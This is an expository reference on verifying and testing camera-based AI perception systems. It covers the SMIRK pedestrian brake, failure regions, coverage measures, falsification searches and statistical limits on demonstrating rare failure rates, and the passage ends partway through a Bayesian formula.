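# Verifying and testing AI perception systems: how far the extent of their failures can be known

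## What a perception system does and what the scope of a failure means

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle, aircraft or robot that turns sensor data into descriptions of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". In camera-based systems, the central step is usually performed by a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that engineers fit to example images. Such networks make errors on some inputs, and these errors matter because brakes and steering act on the networks' outputs. Engineers who verify and test perception systems try to find out before deployment where errors will occur and how often. They draw on software testing, statistics, mathematical proof and the safety standards of the car and aircraft industries.

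### From a scene to a brake command

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents in unusual detail a small system called SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians on country roads that runs only in a simulator. Its camera delivers images of 752 by 480 pixels, which is 360,960 pixels, or a little over a million numbers if each pixel holds three colour values. In a real camera, the lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, which measures how much arrives at each point while the shutter is open. Where too much light arrives, the pixel value sticks at its maximum, and an object in that part of the image may leave no trace. How glare looks also varies from camera to camera and depends on shutter speed and exposure, according to *Robust Glare Detection* (2021), so the same street can produce quite different arrays.

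A radar detects objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from collision (about 78 m for a standing pedestrian and a car at 70 km/h), SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the network, an off-the-shelf object detector called YOLOv5s with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. The detector divides the image into a grid of cells and computes candidate boxes for each cell, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step then removes duplicates among boxes that largely overlap. A remaining box counts as a pedestrian if its score reaches 0.448. The team chose this threshold to keep false boxes at about one per thousand images in a validation set of 27,843. The score is not necessarily a probability, since ordinary training does not ensure that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

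After two further checks, one for unfamiliar images and one for implausible detections such as flying pedestrians, the brake manager applies full braking. In a more automated vehicle, a planner, the software that chooses path and speed, replaces the brake manager. Either way, the output affects the next input. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the sensor produces an image, the network estimates the state of the world, the controller issues a command, the vehicle moves, and the sensor records a different image. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

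At ten images a second, a car travelling at 70 km/h moves just under two metres between images, so an error on a single image may do no harm. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, consider the worse case of an object that stays undetected over consecutive images. The outcome then depends on whether something catches the error in time for full braking to prevent a collision.

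### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

SMIRK's network learned to detect pedestrians from simulated images. Its developers scripted human figures to walk across a road at four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances, along with some walks parallel to the road. The figures in the training data were two men and a woman, and the simulator supplied the correct box for each image. Over ten passes through the data, a training algorithm compared the network's boxes with the correct ones and adjusted the parameters to reduce the difference. The network distinguishes a pedestrian from a traffic cone using these 7.5 million parameters, rather than a description programmed by the developers.

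This process removes two things that ordinary software assurance relies on, traceability and structural coverage. Traceability links each requirement to particular pieces of code, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so an assessor can ask why a line is there. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run, which reveals, for example, a branch of an "if" statement that no test has taken. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from the aviation industry, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace individual weights to requirements, and that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage because every input exercises all neurons to some degree. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists. These substitutes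 measure how thoroughly tests exercise the network, but they do not show that it handles untested images correctly.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the 34 techniques that this car safety standard lists for single software units and found that about 40 per cent do not apply to learned components at all. Others, including boundary value testing and fault injection, carry over unchanged.

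A detector like SMIRK's is difficult to test because a result for one input does not establish how the detector will treat similar inputs. In a conventional program, inputs that take the same branch receive the same treatment, so one test supports a conclusion about many inputs. A network offers no comparable grouping in terms a tester can read. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) focuses on randomness instead. It quotes a report for the European aviation regulator EASA, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic", and argues that repeating a test cannot verify a system whose output is non-deterministic by design. I think that argument goes too far for fixed networks like SMIRK's detector, because their parameters do not change after training and the same input array gives the same boxes, apart from rounding effects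 on some hardware.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) require the network's output to satisfy a postcondition for every input that satisfies a precondition. The precondition is hard to write for pedestrians, because nobody can define "contains a pedestrian" in pixels. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications instead, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. Engineers can also compare the output with the known truth about the scene, as Mitra and colleagues describe, and require the estimated distance to be within a set amount of the true one. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that the specification set a detection range and bounds on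 uncertainty and timing, and account for pose, lighting, occlusion and clothing.

SMIRK's requirements include a position error of at most 50 cm and a miss rate of at most 7 per cent for pedestrians within 50 m. In its tests, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. This rule applies to a single image, whereas the 7 per cent limit applies to failures across many. What counts as a failure depends on the details of such rules. Borg and colleagues show a box around a real pedestrian with an overlap of 0.4, which the rule counts as an error even though braking for that person would be right.

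Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specified system is safe and adequate in real use. SMIRK's specification covers only upright pedestrians, so a version that ignored a man lying on the road could pass verification. Validation would have to determine whether such a braking system is acceptable. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and judging the results, and it can serve either purpose. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set. Usage of these terms varies somewhat. In ISO 21448, the car standard that SMIRK's developers followed, verification deals with known hazardous scenarios, while validation involves looking for unknown ones and estimating how likely a vehicle is to meet them.

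### Where the system operates, and how often it meets what

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, no more than one pedestrian, clear daytime weather and overhead sun. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as all elements of the wider operational domain that satisfy a written specification. Under what it calls the permissive assumption, any condition the specification doesn't mention is included, so an ODD that does not mention road types includes every type. Cheng et al. note that engineers often formalise ODDs incompletely and leave the rest implicit in the images they happened to collect.

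An ODD lists the situations that may occur, and the operational distribution adds how often each one occurs in use. Test data seldom match that distribution. SMIRK's crossing scenarios start at 10, 20, 30 m and so on up to 100 m, with each distance equally common, a pattern that no real road would produce. One in eight of its scripted pedestrians is a child. Borg and colleagues compare this with Swedish figures, in which people under 20 make up 23 per cent of the population, 27 per cent of pedestrian accidents and 12 per cent of fatal ones. None of these percentages gives the share of children among the pedestrians a car actually meets. If the detector misses children more often than adults, its overall miss rate changes with that share, even though the network stays the same.

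### The failure region and four questions about it

An anomaly, as the term is used in the rest of this reference, is an output that is wrong in a way the specification forbids. The inputs that produce it form the failure region:

F = {x in the ODD : the output for x violates the specification}

Here x can be an image, a short sequence of images or a description of a scene (sun height, distance, clothing). Many different images can fit one scene description, so in that case the specification must also state whether one bad image is enough for a violation. Each kind of anomaly has its own region. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and braking for "ghosts". Lowering the confidence threshold would shrink the region of misses and enlarge the region of false boxes.

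What an engineer knows about F is the scope of the failure. It divides into four questions:

- Existence: is F empty?
- Probability: how likely is an input drawn from the operational distribution to fall in F?
- Boundary: where does F end, so that a further change in the scene restores an acceptable output?
- Trigger: which feature of the input brings the anomaly about?

This division is the reference's own working scheme, not one taken from a standard. It is useful because answering one question often leaves the others open. A region can cover a wide range of conditions but be improbable, like heavy snow in a city that rarely has any, or it can be narrow but often encountered, like a single odd signpost on a road that thousands of cars use daily. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives each simulated drive a safety score, negative if the drive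 violates the specification, and defines the failure probability as the chance of a score below a threshold. We can't tell from that probability which drives fail.

### A wrong output is not an unusual input

In the research literature, however, "anomaly detection" usually means searching for inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies it as a type of out-of-distribution detection. SMIRK has an "anomaly detector" in this sense. It compresses and reconstructs the camera image and raises a flag if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, but it does not examine the pedestrian box.

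Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a network can be right on unusual inputs and wrong on ordinary ones. They define the set on which a network f is correct as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. (They call this set the model's "scope", a different use of the word from the one above.) If the specification demands exactly the true answer, F is the part of the ODD outside D_f. They illustrate the argument with a classifier for small photographs of ten kinds of object. It was right on 93.7 per cent of the original test images, 80.4 per cent when brightness was doubled, 55.2 per cent when it was tripled and 37.9 per cent when it was quadrupled. There is no obvious factor at which the images become "unusual". An alarm set at a factor of two would reject mostly correct outputs, and an alarm that accepted all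 the original images would let through the 6.3 per cent that the classifier got wrong.

A third possibility concerns the network's internal representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines whether that representation contains the features the network normally relies on for its prediction. Those features may be absent even when the image looks ordinary and the output is confident.

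### One miss in low sun

Suppose a test car drives towards a low winter sun, a pedestrian crosses 30 m ahead, and the detector returns no box. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) sketches a similar scene. Whether this input belongs to F depends first on the ODD. SMIRK's ODD requires overhead sun, so the input lies outside F for SMIRK. If an ODD does not mention sun height, the input belongs to F under the permissive assumption, and F is therefore not empty.

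Engineers can learn little else from the miss. It could occur in a car that overlooks one low-sun pedestrian in ten or one in ten million. If they searched for a difficult scene, finding one tells them almost nothing about how often such misses happen. They also do not know whether the detector would have found the pedestrian at 25 m, in a darker coat, or with the sun two degrees higher. Any limit they found for sun height might change with another camera or exposure setting.

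The sun may not have caused the failure, since the detector might miss that coat in any light. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) explains that the sun can interfere by shining directly into the camera or by reflecting off a wet road. A remedy for direct glare may not help with reflections. To separate these explanations, engineers would need the same scene with one condition changed at a time.

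Measurements on traffic signs make glare a plausible cause. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, collected 2,157 images of signs in strong sun from 33 dashcam videos. Existing detectors averaged 19.4 on a 100-point score that rewards both finding the signs and placing the boxes accurately, while detectors trained on glare images averaged 42.3. The gain suggests that a shortage of such images in training caused part of the problem, since no training can recover detail that the sensor failed to record. Some of the gain may instead reflect training on similar roads and cameras. Both scores are averages over a collection of glare scenes, so the engineer cannot learn from them at what sun height the misses begin, or how many of a car's journeys will include one.

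## How tests search for perception failures

To find more failures like the low-sun miss, an engineer has to decide which images or scenes to try next and how to tell whether the output is wrong. Test methods differ mainly in how they do these two things. Some also measure "coverage", the share of a set, such as neurons, combinations of scene conditions or failures found earlier, that the tests have reached. None measures coverage of the failure region F, because nobody has a list of what F contains.

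### Judging outputs with and without labels

In the simplest method, developers split a collection of labelled images at random, train the network on one part and run it on the rest, the held-out test set, without searching for failures. This gives them averages, such as a miss rate, and shows which images the network got wrong. But somebody has to label every image, and a rare kind of failure turns up only if the collection happens to include an image that causes it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) makes both criticisms and adds that a random test set may exercise only a small part of the rules a network has learned.

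Metamorphic testing does not need labelled images. The tester changes an image in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then compares the network's outputs for the original and changed images. Mirroring a road image should move the box around a pedestrian to the mirrored position, and darkening the image slightly should leave the box where it was. If g is the change to an image x and h is the matching change to the output, the network f should satisfy f(g(x)) ≈ h(f(x)). The tester supplies images and a list of such changes, and gets back the pairs of images for which this relation fails.

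Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe two tools of this kind. DeepTest shifts, rotates and otherwise transforms images for networks that predict a steering angle. DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow to a road scene. If the relation is right and the outputs violate it, at least one of them must be wrong, though the tester doesn't yet know which. A detector that misses the pedestrian in both images still passes. The relation also stops holding when the image is too dark for the pedestrian to be visible.

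Pei and colleagues compared networks with each other instead of checking their outputs against labels. They ran three networks built for the same task on the same image and looked for disagreements. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is wrong. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker copy of the image it turned right, towards the guardrail. This method can't reveal an error that all three networks share, and the three steering networks had learned from the same set of driving images.

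### Combinations of conditions, and whole scenarios

A tester who can control the scene can use a combinatorial test plan, which lists the factors that might matter and covers their combinations in relatively few tests. SMIRK's four walking speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances make 280 combinations. Full pairwise coverage, where every pair of values occurs together at least once, needs at least 70 tests because there are 70 pairs of angle and distance. Seventy are enough if the tester spreads the four speeds evenly over them. This plan runs only a quarter of the 280 combinations, so a miss that needs one particular speed, angle and distance will probably go undetected. The plan also omits a pedestrian at 15 m, which is not one of the ten distances, and any factor that nobody listed.

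Photographs from real roads come without a list of factors such as sun height or clothing. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called Input Domain Coverage, which compresses each image into a few numbers and counts combinations of them, and reports that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. A tester may struggle to interpret a gap in the coverage, though, because the compressed numbers need not correspond to recognizable factors.

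Scenario simulation tests perception in a closed loop with the vehicle's controls instead of on single images, so a wrong bounding box counts as a failure only if the vehicle then violates a safety requirement. Mitra and colleagues describe Scenic, a programming language in which engineers specify a road, the people and vehicles on it, and how they may behave. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. For example, a pedestrian may step out anywhere between 20 and 60 m ahead. A simulator such as CARLA (for cars) or X-Plane (for aircraft) then runs scenes drawn from this distribution. Scenic's companion toolkit, VerifAI, can sample scenes to estimate how often the vehicle violates a requirement, or search them for a violation. Engineers have used both tools on a network that steers taxiing aircraft and on a full-size automated car, which they tested in simulation and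 on the road.

Simulating a long drive once can take hours or days, so Scenic's developers also build long scenarios out of short ones. For some safety requirements, VerifAI can run the short scenarios in parallel and combine the results, with the same statistical guarantee as simulating the whole drive.

### One falsification loop, step by step

Falsification uses the result of each test to choose the next. It needs a measure of how close each run came to violating the specification, because a "pass" alone doesn't help choose the next test. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests an emergency brake that fails if the car comes within 1 m of a crossing pedestrian while still moving. A suitable safety margin for this rule is the smallest gap while the car is moving, minus 1 m. The search looks for tests that bring this margin below zero.

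This example uses invented numbers. A pedestrian steps into the lane and stops. The car brakes at 8 m/s², and the detector takes 0.2 seconds to trigger the brake in high sun but 0.7 seconds in low sun, when it misses several images in a row. If the car is travelling at v metres per second, starts d metres from the pedestrian and begins braking after t seconds, the closest gap between them is d − vt − v²/16 metres.

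| Run | Speed | Initial distance | Sun height | Delay | Closest gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 km/h | 40 m | 40° | 0.2 s | 25.2 m | 24.2 m |
| 2 | 55 km/h | 40 m | 40° | 0.2 s | 22.4 m | 21.4 m |
| 3 | 50 km/h | 30 m | 40° | 0.2 s | 15.2 m | 14.2 m |
| 4 | 50 km/h | 40 m | 15° | 0.7 s | 18.2 m | 17.2 m |
| 5 | 50 km/h | 30 m | 15° | 0.7 s | 8.2 m | 7.2 m |
| 6 | 55 km/h | 30 m | 15° | 0.7 s | 4.7 m | 3.7 m |
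| 7 | 61 km/h | 30 m | 15° | 0.7 s | 0.2 m | −0.8 m |

Runs 2 to 4 each change one condition of run 1. The shorter distance and the lower sun reduce the margin most, so the search combines them in run 5. Run 6 adds the higher speed from run 2, and a random change to that speed produces the violation in run 7. The search algorithm receives only the three conditions and the margin, not the delay, which arises inside the simulation when the detector processes the images.

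A violation doesn't by itself show that perception failed, because at a high enough speed and a short enough distance no brake could stop the car in time. To check, the engineer can repeat run 7 with the sun at 40°. The gap is then 8.7 m, so the slow detection in the original run caused the violation.

The margin also doesn't show how severe a collision is. The gap can't fall below zero, so a light touch and a hard impact both score −1 m. With an initial speed of 65 km/h, the car in this example would hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. Sorokin and colleagues particularly want to find high-speed collisions, so they measure both distance and speed. Their search starts with 20 scenarios spread over the parameter ranges and runs for three hours. In each round, a genetic algorithm selects promising scenarios, mixes their values in pairs and randomly changes some of them.

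Running a large network inside every simulation takes a lot of computation. Mitra and colleagues describe how Dreossi and co-workers reduce it. They first replace the network with a much simpler function and use it to find the situations in which a wrong output would make a safe run unsafe. They then search only those situations for images that make the real network go wrong. They found failures this way in driving systems whose networks had hundreds of millions of parameters.

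### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as a substitute for structural coverage of code. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network; it combines numbers from the previous layer into a single output. For a test set T and a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (all neurons)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* counts only neurons that every input activates, but the prose definition counts neurons that at least one input activates. In the paper's toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, which gives a coverage of 0.625.

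The argument for the measure is an analogy with code coverage. A test can't expose a bug in a line of code that it never runs, and an inactive neuron has no influence on the output. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input that ran all the code activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. They illustrate the danger with a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, an error that ordinary test images could miss because they rarely activate its "nose" and "red" neurons together. The example fits the measure's definition poorly, because one photograph of a nose and another of a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together.

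Their tool alters an image step by step to increase both the disagreement between networks and the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. It may brighten or darken the whole image, or add rectangles that imitate an obstruction or dirt on the lens. In tests on fifteen networks, it produced about one disagreement a second on a laptop. Its inputs achieved 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

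That result leaves open whether the coverage helped to find the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such discoveries to the search for adversarial inputs (images altered to cause errors) rather than to high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and errors on eight networks, two of which steer a car. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, to which they added a term that pushes inactive neurons to respond. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets. They correlated the coverage of each set with the share of its images that the network got wrong. Two attacks and four thresholds per network gave 64 correlations, of which 2 were strongly positive and 33 negative.

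Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one experiment with handwritten digits, raising coverage by about 40 per cent led the network to classify 45 per cent of the images as an eight. Measured coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. For one steering network, the unaltered images covered 78 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 0.7 per cent at a threshold of 0.75.

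A "defect" in this experiment is a successful attack, which differs from an ordinary failure such as missing a pedestrian in low sun. The added term also competes with the attack's objective in determining how the pixels change. Attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time on average without the term, but only 35 per cent at its heaviest weight. Some of the negative correlations may come from this competition rather than from coverage itself. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test sets made with *DeepXplore*'s own tool and again found no strong positive correlation. They warn against making neuron coverage the target when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

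Other researchers have responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's normal output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach; another counts outputs beyond that range. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) justifies such measures on the grounds that network states rarely produced by familiar inputs are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar ones. NLC, a criterion from 2023, uses no thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, individually and together.

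Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two inputs, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes all the original tests. NLC's developers therefore count a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

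The newest evidence comes from language models rather than image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a range of coverage criteria, including NLC. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with noise, which suggests that the criteria respond to novelty rather than error. The criteria were better at measuring variety, and tracked how varied the test inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations. If these results carry over to camera-based systems, an engineer could use coverage to detect a test set with too little variety, but a high score would not be evidence that few failures remain.

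### Coverage measured against known failures

Two recent studies use "coverage" in a different sense and compare the failures a search finds with a collection of known ones. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car crosses an intersection while a second car approaches from one of four directions. At each of 23 time steps, the first car receives the other car's relative position and velocity with errors added, rather than camera images, so a complete error sequence has 92 numbers. The task is to find error sequences that lead to a collision.

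Wang and colleagues generate the sequences with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples of a desired kind in many small steps. In each round, the model proposes 256 sequences, and the simulator computes the smallest distance between the cars in each. The tenth with the smallest distances sets a new cutoff, and the model trains on all stored sequences that meet it. The rounds continue until the sequences produce collisions or the cutoff stops falling.

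To judge the result, they first collected collisions by brute force, simulating random errors for three weeks on a computer cluster. For a car coming from the south, this took 707 million simulations and produced 1,028 collisions. They also ran the cross-entropy method, an older search method that repeatedly fits a bell-shaped distribution to the best samples.

| Other car comes from | Collision rate, random errors | Collision rate, diffusion model | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
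|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0.80 | no collisions found |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model's collision rate measures how efficiently the model finds collisions, not how often the car would crash. Coverage is roughly the share of the collisions found by brute force that have a generated collision nearby. Density is high if the generated collisions concentrate where the brute-force ones are common. The diffusion model's density is between 0.87 and 0.96. For a car coming from the west, the model generated collisions near fewer than half of those found by brute force.

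Both scores depend on a reference collection of only one to two thousand collisions per direction. If a type makes up one in a thousand of all collisions, a random sample of 1,028 has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none of that type, and the coverage score couldn't show that it was missing. Wang and colleagues also made assumptions about the errors, drawing them from a bell curve independently at each step and making them large enough to produce a reasonable number of collisions. But a detector that overlooks an object may well keep overlooking it in the next images. The study therefore identifies error sequences that would be dangerous for this car, but doesn't establish whether any perception system would produce them.

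*SimFusion* aims to reduce the computation that simulation requires. Its detailed simulator for the braking tests models vehicle physics and the car's laser scanner (the obstacle detection here doesn't use a camera), while its simpler one skips perception and gives the software the true positions of obstacles. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both. The verdicts agreed for 78.5 per cent of scenarios with one driving system and 62.3 per cent with the other. They then trained a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's parameters. During the search, a scenario runs in the simpler simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, and otherwise in the detailed one.

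In the braking scenario, *SimFusion* found an average of 247 failures per three-hour search, all confirmed in the detailed simulator. The detailed simulator alone found 76, the less detailed one 17, and a search that used a learned model to predict safety scores found 164. Across all three scenarios, *SimFusion* found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all four methods, grouped similar ones into clusters and counted the clusters each method had reached. In the braking scenario, *SimFusion* reached 94 per cent of the clusters. The search with predicted scores found 164 failures but reached only 11 per cent of the clusters, fewer than the simpler simulator reached with 17 failures, so a large number of failures can be many versions of the same few. In a second scenario, where a slower car cuts in,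 *SimFusion* scored 100 per cent because it reached every cluster that any of the four methods had found, but a fifth method that found new kinds of failure would lower that score. Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of braking scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator and re-ran them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed.

### When a search finds nothing

A confirmed violation shows that F is not empty, at least for the simulated system, but a search that finds none doesn't show that F is empty. Both studies contain examples. The cross-entropy method ran for roughly 32 hours on the car from the south and found no collisions, although brute force had already found 1,028. Six searches in the simpler simulator ran 3,675 cut-in tests without a confirmed failure, while searches in the detailed simulator averaged 129 failures in 320 tests.

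These searches missed failures for different reasons. The low-fidelity simulator left out part of what causes the failures, so more searching wouldn't have helped. The cross-entropy method assumed a distribution whose shape didn't fit the widely scattered collisions. Falsification can also miss failures, because it relies on the margin shrinking as the search gets closer to one. If a detector works well until the sun lines up with a particular signpost, the margin may stay large right up to the miss, so nothing guides the search towards it.

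If a search finds no failures, an engineer can conclude that the system met its specification in the runs carried out, in that simulator and within those parameter ranges. If the runs cover every case on a finite list, such as SMIRK's 280 crossing combinations, and the system behaves the same way whenever a run is repeated, the conclusion holds for the whole list. It doesn't extend to distances between those tested or to a real camera. A guided search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate, because the algorithm picks tests in which the system comes close to failing, regardless of how often they occur on the road. Enough random draws from the operational distribution can bound that rate.

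When a search finds no failures in a new version of a detector, the result is more informative if the engineer knows what the search is capable of finding. The engineer can check this by running the search, with the same time budget, on an earlier version with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, finding nothing in the new version is only weak evidence that it has no faults. The engineer has some reason to think that the new version is free of similar faults if the search finds the known one quickly.

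## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

To put an upper limit on a failure rate, an engineer draws each test at random from the operational distribution. Suppose the detector fails on a share p of such tests. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is 5 per cent or less, a detector that fails this often would rarely get through the whole series. The engineer can then claim "failure probability below p" at 95 per cent confidence. Solving for n gives:

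(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. Forty-two random encounters without a miss would be enough to support SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent missed pedestrians.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular detector meets the limit. Of all detectors with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, 5 per cent would pass all 2,995 tests by luck. A good detector can also fail the trial. One that fails once in 10,000 tests, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995. An engineer can allow for this by planning a longer trial that permits some failures, with about 4.7/p tests for one failure or 6.3/p for two.

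The result also depends on what counts as one test. A run of 2,995 images without a miss supports a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but a system processing ten images a second could still miss up to 36 times an hour. Most of those misses might do no harm, so safety targets are usually set as crashes or dangerous failures per mile or per hour.

### Road deaths and flight hours

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury.

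These distances are minimums because they assume no failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the vehicles' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. The distance is so long because the two rates are close together. A fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human rate would have an 87 per cent chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that permits up to two deaths.

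Civil aviation requires some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure, so they don't consider the target unreasonable. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft.

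Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

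They also examined whether repairing faults during testing would reduce the time needed. A reliability growth model uses the record of earlier failures and repairs to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

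Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot demonstrate reliability at this level, but this does not set a fixed limit for all software. In a 2011 follow-up, also titled *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject the numerical limits that others had attributed to them and note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, more of the doubt is about whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs are correct. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

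### When 3,000 images are not 3,000 tests

The formula requires independent tests, but consecutive video images are nearly identical. A camera that takes ten images a second records 40 of the same pedestrian, in the same coat and light, during a four-second approach. If the detector finds this person in the first image, it will probably do so in most of the others. If the result were the same in all 40 images of each encounter, 3,000 images would amount to only 75 independent tests, which support a miss rate below about 4 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Even 75 may be too high if all the encounters took place on one street on one afternoon. Counting encounters, or whole drives, is safer than counting images.

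The tests must also come from the operational distribution. Suppose 1 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun and the test set contains none of them. The detector could pass any number of tests and still have an overall miss rate of 1 per cent, because it might miss every pedestrian in low sun. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of ordinary software can also differ greatly from one user to another, and they knew of no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

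Someone or something also has to recognise each failure. If the people checking the outputs notice only half of the misses, the engineer needs twice as many tests to support the same claim. More tests don't help with misses that the checkers never notice, such as when glare hides a pedestrian from both them and the detector. Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and the detector really fails once in a million images, there will be about a thousand false reports for every real failure, and someone has to check them all. Butler and Finelli note that judging an output often takes much longer than producing it. A simulator supplies the true positions at once, but the doubts about simulators then apply.

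### What carries over after retraining

A count of failure-free tests applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair to ordinary software can do unlimited damage to its reliability, and that only a long period of failure-free running can restore confidence. Engineers can see which lines of a program have changed, but retraining can change all 7.5 million parameters of a detector like SMIRK's at once, and nobody can tell from the parameters which earlier results still hold. The new version may find more pedestrians in low sun but miss some at dusk whom the old version found.

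Repeating the old tests helps catch such losses. But if the developers have added the failed images to the training data, passing those images again is little evidence that the system will handle new ones. The engineer needs fresh random tests for a new bound.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine these tests with earlier evidence. It starts with a belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with each result. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini derive:

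P(no failure in the next t hours, after t₀ hours without one) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

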